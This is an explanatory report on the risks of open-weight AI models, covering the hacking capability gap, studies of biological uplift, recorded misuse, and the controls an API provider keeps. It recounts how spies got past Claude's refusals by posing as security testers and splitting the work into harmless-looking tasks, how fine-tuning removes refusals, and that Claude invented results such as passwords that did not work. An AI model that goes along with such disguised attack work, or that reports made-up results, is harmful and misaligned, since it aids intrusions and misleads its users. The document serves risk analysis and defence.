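A closed model, Mythos Preview, had done similar work earlier. In Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs and 8 of 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Axios, which reported the results in June, said the longest successful attempt on Windows took 5.7 hours. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six do not show that it is the better model, because Anthropic counted individual repairs, while Epoch AI counted versions of Firefox, and an attacker needs only one usable repair in each version.

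### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's own estimate of the gap in hacking ability, based on an index of several cybersecurity benchmarks, is longer than these results might suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

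Anthropic's test, in contrast, put GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview, which implies a gap of four to five months. Both findings can be right, because an index averages over many skills, while Anthropic measured exploit development, where GLM-5.3 had improved most. Irregular's scenarios suggest a longer gap, since Irregular saw the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

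AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest British result, compares Moonshot AI's model with Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones, and neither finished the hardest network. The gap is four months if measured to October, when Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, and five if measured to November, when the weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while openly available models have become more capable. Open models had thus caught up with at least part of the April jump, which AISI had been unable to predict.

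Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. In October 2025, the average lag was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag on particular skills can differ from the average. In September 2026, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

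| Source | Open model | What it was tested on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4–5 months |
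| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | General ability | About 3 months on average |

The evidence is mixed on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking. Its hacking ability matched a closed model from February 2026, while its general ability matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest a larger lag in hacking, but they come from different months and different open models.

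The choice of closed models can also change the result. A comparison limited to publicly available closed models leaves out those that developers offer only to vetted customers or keep to themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, so this kind of comparison would have missed it for a time. Task length matters too. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on a simulated network, where one failure can end the run. Many general benchmarks consist of short questions.

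The best current estimate is that the top open-weight model is about four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A more precise figure would depend on the choice of test and release date.

### The gap as preparation time

AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. When a new closed model can find or exploit software flaws that older models could not, its developer can give it to the people who maintain important software and restrict what everyone else does with it. The maintainers then have time to find and repair the flaws before a similar open model is released. After that, attackers can use the same abilities without a provider's safeguards.

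Anthropic followed this reasoning with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is evidence that a head start can be useful, but users aren't protected from a flaw until someone repairs it and they install the repair.

Installing software fixes can take a long time because, as Axios explains, IT departments often have to check that a fix won't crash their systems, and many fixes require them to switch systems off for a while. Suppose a software company needs two months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and a hospital needs another three to install the fixes. The hospital will finish two months early if an open model catches up after seven months, but will be exposed for a month if one catches up after four. Whether the hospital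 is protected in time can therefore depend on whether AISI's lowest or highest estimate is right.

In its Firefox experiments, Epoch AI found that fixing a flaw can help attackers, because a published fix shows them where to look. GLM-5.3 took less than two days to use that information. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and to get them to users faster. They don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

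The gap is also only an estimate from past models, and it could be shorter than four months. Z.ai's two months of post-training show how quickly an open model can improve. A developer that waits two weeks before publishing weights adds roughly a tenth to the lower estimate of four months.

A column in Lawfare argues that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. But restrictions can support that preparation, since even one that eventually fails gives defenders time. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers no longer receive updates, so for these a delay helps only if the owners replace them or disconnect them from the network.

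## Could open weights help someone make a biological weapon?

A few months' delay helps software companies because they can fix a flaw in weeks. Protecting a population from a new disease takes much longer, and a successful biological attack could kill far more people than an attack on a computer network. AI companies and governments worry most about people without expert training, who might be able to use a model where they once would have needed years of study or a willing expert.

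### Knowledge, materials and skill

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs knowledge, materials, equipment and the skill to use them, and a model can directly supply only the knowledge. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but would mostly fail against a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead. A state can hire its own biologists, so open weights probably matter more to individuals and small groups.

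Biologists call the unwritten part of laboratory skill tacit knowledge. People who doubt that chatbots add much danger often point to it, because a text cannot teach manual skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers very different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the most basic skills matter most for misuse, so inexperience is a weak defence. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, though those students had teachers, equipment and several years to learn.

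### Tests on a computer

The easiest way to test a model for dangerous knowledge is to compare its answers with experts' answers to the same questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This kind of test doesn't measure what a beginner could do with the model's answers.

Researchers can test that by giving some people a model and others only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran such a test on computers with 57 beginners and eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one long programming task each, either with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

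The beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, the beginners with AI did better than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

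The models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, were closed, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. So in mid-2025, keeping the weights secret did not reliably keep this kind of information from users.

### Tests in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial used models of the same generation and had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

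Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but it cannot rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

Other results from the trial hint at a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. More of its members also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong's team combined the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. However, both groups named YouTube as their most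 useful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell during the trial.

The trial used closed models, but without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Its results are a reasonable guide to how much an open-weight model of similar ability could have helped a beginner. They are less useful as a guide to a real attack, in which the attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials.

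Many people took the result as proof that practical skill was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, challenged that reading. They went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with planning at a computer, followed by work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people as planning correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded at the task. They found from the notebooks that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%.

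So bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, and nobody has shown that better advice would have helped them.

A trial with beginners also leaves out people who already have laboratory skills. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, all involving scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

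### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing a model, developers usually check whether it refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to estimate how dangerous the larger model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm.

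OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who knew a lot about machine learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this part themselves by making internal versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release these versions.

The researchers tested whether these versions would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared the versions with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" level. They also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

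| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten expert knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | About 3–5 points above R1-0528 |

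The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss beat human experts' score on the long written answers, while the released version scored zero because it refused every question. But the fine-tuned version fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability, which stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

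Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not advance them significantly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

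OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the study understates what an attacker could already have got from them and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But the researchers admit that more data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous version. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models. If each new open model is allowed to score three points more than the last, ten releases can add 30 points through increases that each look small.

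OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which was to explain what would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them with METR or publish them. Readers can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with o3 but not how close either model came to those thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

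### How GLM-5.2 handles sensitive requests

The study's reassuring result applies to models available in August 2025. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to develop biological weapons.

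Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% in OpenAI's tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in a test by CAISI, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. The questions cover physics, chemistry and biology and do not measure weapons knowledge. But the scores make it likely that open-weight models have passed the general level of capability at which companies began adding safeguards. No developer has published a study like OpenAI's for a model as capable as GLM-5.2.

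CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than American models with their safeguards on, and in more detail. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so wrong answers counted the same as correct ones.

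SaferAI used different tests and found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks, according to The Next Web. SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology. The tasks also have legitimate uses, so a model that refused them all would also have turned away vaccine researchers. Both sets of tests indicate that GLM-5.2's own refusals offer little protection, but neither measures how much its answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

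### Models trained on biological data

Some open models are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025 after training it on trillions of letters of DNA. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Like the AlphaFold 3 reproductions, it is a tool for people who know some biology, so it is more likely to help a trained scientist than a beginner.

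Its developers published the weights, code and training data, but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They reported that the model did poorly on such viruses as a result. Leaving out data works best when the model does not need it for its main purpose. For gpt-oss, OpenAI halved several sets of biological training data rather than removing them, and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

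There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI produces a biological weapon") recounts the best-known result, in which an AI system for drug discovery produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, because someone has to make them and many may not work as predicted.

### Is caution justified before there is proof?

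Many scientists think current protections are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review. The laboratory trial supports this view, since the fourfold advantage that models gave in computer-based tests fell to an uncertain 1.4-fold in the laboratory. A policy based only on question sets would have overestimated how much those models could help beginners. It could also have kept useful models from medical researchers.

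Those who favour caution reply that a test that finds no danger proves little. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes him in arguing that developers of open-weight models need to take particular care before release, because they cannot take the weights back.

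The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose an attack that kills a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, an expected loss of 100 lives a year. If a model made the attack 1.42 times as likely, the expected loss would rise to 142. Over the trial's plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, it would be between 74 and 262. A small and uncertain effect can therefore justify some precautions. But nobody knows the real starting probability, and if it were a hundred times lower, the same 1.42 multiplier would add less than one expected death every two years. The trial's estimate also covers only laboratory tasks, and an attacker would face other obstacles.

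Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. For open weights, the case for testing first is stronger than that for a permanent ban, because a developer can still publish after a delay. Repeating the laboratory trial with a current model would show whether the model's better advice changes the result. The last trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, six weeks longer than Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

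## What misuse of open models has been recorded?

Investigators have documented far more harm from open image generators than from open language models. Offenders have used image generators to make sexual images of children since at least 2023, and there is good evidence that many of them use open models. When criminals use language models, investigators often can't tell which model they used.

Evidence that an open model was misused is strong when investigators find the model's name in an attacker's files or code, or when the misuse would have been impossible without access to its weights. Offenders' statements about their tools are weaker evidence. Finding open-source software in an attack is weaker still, because such software can send requests to a closed model.

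### Sexual images of children

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, published an early warning, *Generative ML and CSAM*. The study found that hobbyists had improved open image models until the models could produce realistic pornography of adults, and that offenders were using the same models and techniques to produce sexual images of children.

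At that time, realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offenders' online communities. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) later put the share at around 1%. But the proportion of AI images that looked like photographs rose from 66% in the first sample to 82.8% in the second.

Thorn named Stable Diffusion 1.5, published in October 2022, as the base model most popular with these offenders. It was still the most popular two years later, although developers had released better image models. In December 2023 the Stanford group found abuse images in the model's training data. LAION, the non-profit that had compiled the dataset, took it down, but this did not affect the copies of the model that people already had.

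More recent evidence comes from *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. The report calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such images with AI. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models that offenders had adapted for this purpose, some trained on images of identified victims. This is firm evidence of misuse because offenders need the original model's weights to make and exchange such models.

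Some image files also contain a record of the model and software that produced them, though many do not. Offenders discuss their tools, and members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the company could identify them.

The evidence shows that many offenders use open models, but not what share of AI-generated child sexual abuse images comes from them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts AI images from any model, open or closed. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise. It also warns that the totals depend on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports.

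The charity found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF assessed 15,036 AI images and videos in 2024 and 2025 together, so the total for 2024 was

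15,036 − 8,029 = 7,007

and all but 13 of those were still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos soared, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders had moved from images to video. Compared with 2024, the IWF found still images about 1.8 times as fast in the first half of 2026. That is a large increase, but a smaller one than the comparison with 2025 suggests.

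These images harm real children. Offenders use AI to turn existing pictures of known victims into new and often more extreme ones, so people whose abuse ended years ago find new images of themselves circulating. Thorn adds that realistic fakes make it harder for investigators to identify children being abused now.

### Images of adults and classmates

There is less evidence about adult victims, and it seldom shows which model was used. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, which announced the 2023 study, warned that people were also making realistic sexual images of adults without their consent, and that some were using the images for harassment and extortion.

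In South Korea in 2024, Telegram groups circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes. The victims came from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military, and 92% of them were teenagers or in their twenties. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The IWF's account of the case does not name the model used.

Many such images come from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The app's operator may be running an open model, but usually neither the user nor the victim can tell which one. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These reports don't establish that AI was used, and some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing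 software.

The largest recorded episode involved a hosted model, xAI's Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, after it gained a one-click feature for editing pictures. These totals are not comparable with the IWF's, because "sexualised" is a much broader category than the illegal material that the IWF counts. But the episode shows that keeping the weights secret does little to prevent misuse if the provider's own safeguards are weak.

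### Criminal chatbots and malware

Criminals have sold chatbots for fraud and hacking since at least 2023. That July, the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, which could write convincing phishing emails. According to SlashNext, it ran on GPT-J, a model EleutherAI published in 2021. In 2025 another security firm, Cato Networks, examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other used Grok through xAI's API, so not all criminal chatbots are built on open models.

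By June 2026, criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen API keys could download GLM-5.2, a capable open model, and make their own, according to Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards. These discussions are evidence of interest in misusing the model, but not of a completed crime. Baker also thought that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

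A firmer case comes from Ukraine, where the national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that hackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to government officials. Once on a computer, the program used a language model to write commands for collecting information. Its code specified the model as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. But the malware used a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face instead of running it locally, so a service provider handled the requests and could have blocked them.

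The best-known example of malware that uses a local model is PromptLock, a prototype built by researchers at New York University. The security firm ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the program, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, published three weeks earlier, to write code for a ransomware attack. The researchers then explained that it was theirs. PromptLock shows that such malware can be built, but nobody had attacked anyone with it.

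### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream reported that AI agents had attacked an Asian government over four days. The *Financial Times* identified the targets as Taiwanese. According to TechRadar (2026), the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

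Dream's evidence was unusually detailed. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an archive of about 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace. The attackers worked in waves, running up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July and said the agencies had dealt with them. But Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so the details rest largely on the firm's word (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Dream sells defences against AI attacks and benefits from the publicity.

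The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, so the phrase "fully autonomous" in SecureWorld's headline is an overstatement. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable human operator must have chosen the target and set the objective.

The attack also does not show that someone misused an open-weight model. The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent platforms. These programs pass a task to a language model, carry out the steps it proposes and return the results to it. The user chooses the model, which can be a closed one reached through an API. Axios correctly referred to open-source agents, but TechRadar reported that the attack used "eight open-source AI models". Eight agents can all use the same model, and that model can be closed.

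Blanchard and Satter's report does not name the model. The recovered files might identify it, because users of an agent platform normally have to specify a model in its settings. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has identified the attackers, though the security news site OODAloop reports strong evidence that they used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

| Case | Model | Evidence that identifies the model |
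|---|---|---|
| Adapted models on abuse forums, to 2025 | Open image models, most often Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Firm: offenders exchange altered weights |
| South Korean deepfakes, 2024 | Unknown | None |
| Sexualised images on X, 2026 | Grok (closed) | Firm: made with xAI's own service |
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J (open) | Moderate: a security firm's report |
| Later WormGPT chatbots, 2025 | Mixtral (open) and Grok (closed) | Fairly firm: a security firm examined both |
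| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open, but hosted) | Firm: named in the malware's code |
| Attack on Taiwan, 2026 | Unknown | None: only the agent software is known |

### Black October

By autumn 2026, criminals could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview in tests of exploit development. On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the feared wave of attacks had not come. He saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but not attacks of a new order.

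In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert was responding to warnings like this, which he treated as a testable prediction that open models would soon cripple computer infrastructure.

Within weeks, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws included one in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and developing code, and another nicknamed PHP2Shell. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions of dollars. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He admitted that "fine" was too mild a word for a period in which the software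 industry would have to change how it works at considerable cost. So far, though, the disruption had mostly affected companies running large digital services, and public infrastructure had kept working.

The surge in disclosures is good evidence that people are finding serious flaws faster, which Lambert attributes to AI. But it is weak evidence about open models. A disclosure means that someone has found a flaw and made it public, often with a fix, not that anyone has used it in an attack. Open and closed models may both have helped find the flaws, since Anthropic's partners and Z.ai had each reported finding thousands, but those totals don't show which model found the ones disclosed in October.

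Open models may matter more after the disclosure. As Epoch AI's Firefox experiments showed, GLM-5.3 can turn published repairs into working attacks, so an attacker with an open model can work from each disclosed flaw until users install the repair. That would be true even if closed models had found every flaw in October. This risk is a reason to expect misuse, though it doesn't show that any has occurred.

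Lambert cites nothing that ties the Binance theft to a particular model, so the theft does not count as a recorded misuse of an open model. He also notes that hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before capable AI models existed.

### Why so little misuse is visible

Anthropic could report criminal uses of Claude in 2025 because it had records of them, but nobody keeps such records for downloaded weights. Travis Lanham of the security firm Armadin told Axios that an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally can operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used only if they obtain the attacker's files, find the model's name in malware or read about it on a forum.

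A simple calculation shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose criminals carry out 20 attacks with downloaded models, and investigators have a 5% chance of identifying the model in each. The chance that they identify none is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

If criminals carried out 20 attacks with a closed model and the provider had a 50% chance of noticing each one, the chance of it missing all 20 would be about one in a million. The real detection rates are unknown, but with rates like these, the public would probably hear of about ten attacks with the closed model and one or none with open models, even if both were equally common.

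Misuse of Claude is reported more often than misuse of GLM, but this doesn't show that criminals prefer Claude, because misuse of Claude is also easier to detect. They might prefer it, since closed models are more capable and a stolen API key saves the cost of hardware. The trade in stolen keys suggests that some do.

Image abuse is better documented because offenders share the images, so analysts can find them without access to the offenders' computers. But offenders also keep adapted models on their own machines and exchange them through encrypted networks, so the IWF expects that many more of these models exist than it has found.

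If attackers had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or power stations across a country, people would have noticed the attacks even without knowing which model was involved. No such attacks had occurred by 6 October, which is real evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster. The lack of reported misuse is much weaker evidence about theft and espionage, because victims can take months to discover an intrusion and may never learn what tools the intruder used.

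## What can a company control through an API that it cannot control after release?

A company that serves a model through an API can read users' requests, refuse some of them and stop serving a customer. These controls don't prevent all misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off, whereas Z.ai cannot monitor or cut off someone running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

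### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, at times sending several requests per second.

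Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The spies got around this by claiming to test defences for legitimate security firms and setting tasks that each looked harmless by itself. This let them start the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the automatic filters for detecting signs of hacking.

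Banning an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. But Anthropic's warning at least allowed the victims to start looking for the intruders. No provider could have given that warning if the group had used downloaded weights.

This account is based on Anthropic's own records. The company did not name the victims, and CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* quotes an independent analyst, Michal Wozniak, who thought the episode was exaggerated and called it advanced automation. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its output. These doubts concern how much Claude achieved and don't affect the finding that the provider could detect the campaign and respond.

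### Which controls survive publication

A provider can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. After the weights are published, the only safeguard built into them is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which fine-tuning can remove. Developers also publish separate filters, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that, according to The Next Web, checks text and images against written rules. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add such a filter, but a criminal running the model for their own use has no reason to.

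A company that serves a model through an API can log requests and compare them, which helps because some attacks are visible only across many requests. A request to scan a network could come from an employee testing it, but similar requests about 30 unrelated organisations look much more suspicious. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for most business customers whose data it previously did not store. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the need to compare requests as the reason. Once weights are public, only the person or company running the model can keep logs.

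*Rate limits.* Solaiman and colleagues point out that a provider can cap how many requests a user sends. This slows large automated campaigns, although a user can get around the cap by opening more accounts, as the companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly did. Someone running downloaded weights is limited only by their hardware.

An API provider can close a user's account, but this achieves little if the user can open another under a false name, so providers increasingly check who their users are. A developer that releases weights can also check identities before allowing a download, but only once, and it cannot take the file back from someone who turns out to be dishonest.

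A provider can tighten safeguards such as filters for every API user at once, but people running an open-weight model don't have to install a corrected version.

*Withdrawing the model.* A provider can switch off a hosted model, as the US government ordered Anthropic to do with two of its models in June 2026. An open-weight developer can only ask websites to remove the files. Solaiman and colleagues think these requests can still limit how many malicious people obtain a model. They are most useful soon after release, before many people have copies.

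### Trusted access

Filters struggle with hacking because attackers and defenders make similar requests. Suppose a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of honest ones, and that 100 requests in a million are malicious. It will block

0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious requests

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 honest requests

or about 105 honest requests for every malicious one. Security professionals would suffer most, since their work looks most like an attack. If the provider knows who they are, it can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else.

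Through an API, a provider can offer the same model in two forms. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The company sells Fable to the public with extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and biological misuse, and reserves Mythos for vetted users. A developer cannot maintain this distinction after publishing the weights, because everyone has the same file.

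Anthropic first gave a small group access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. According to hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation, the company monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

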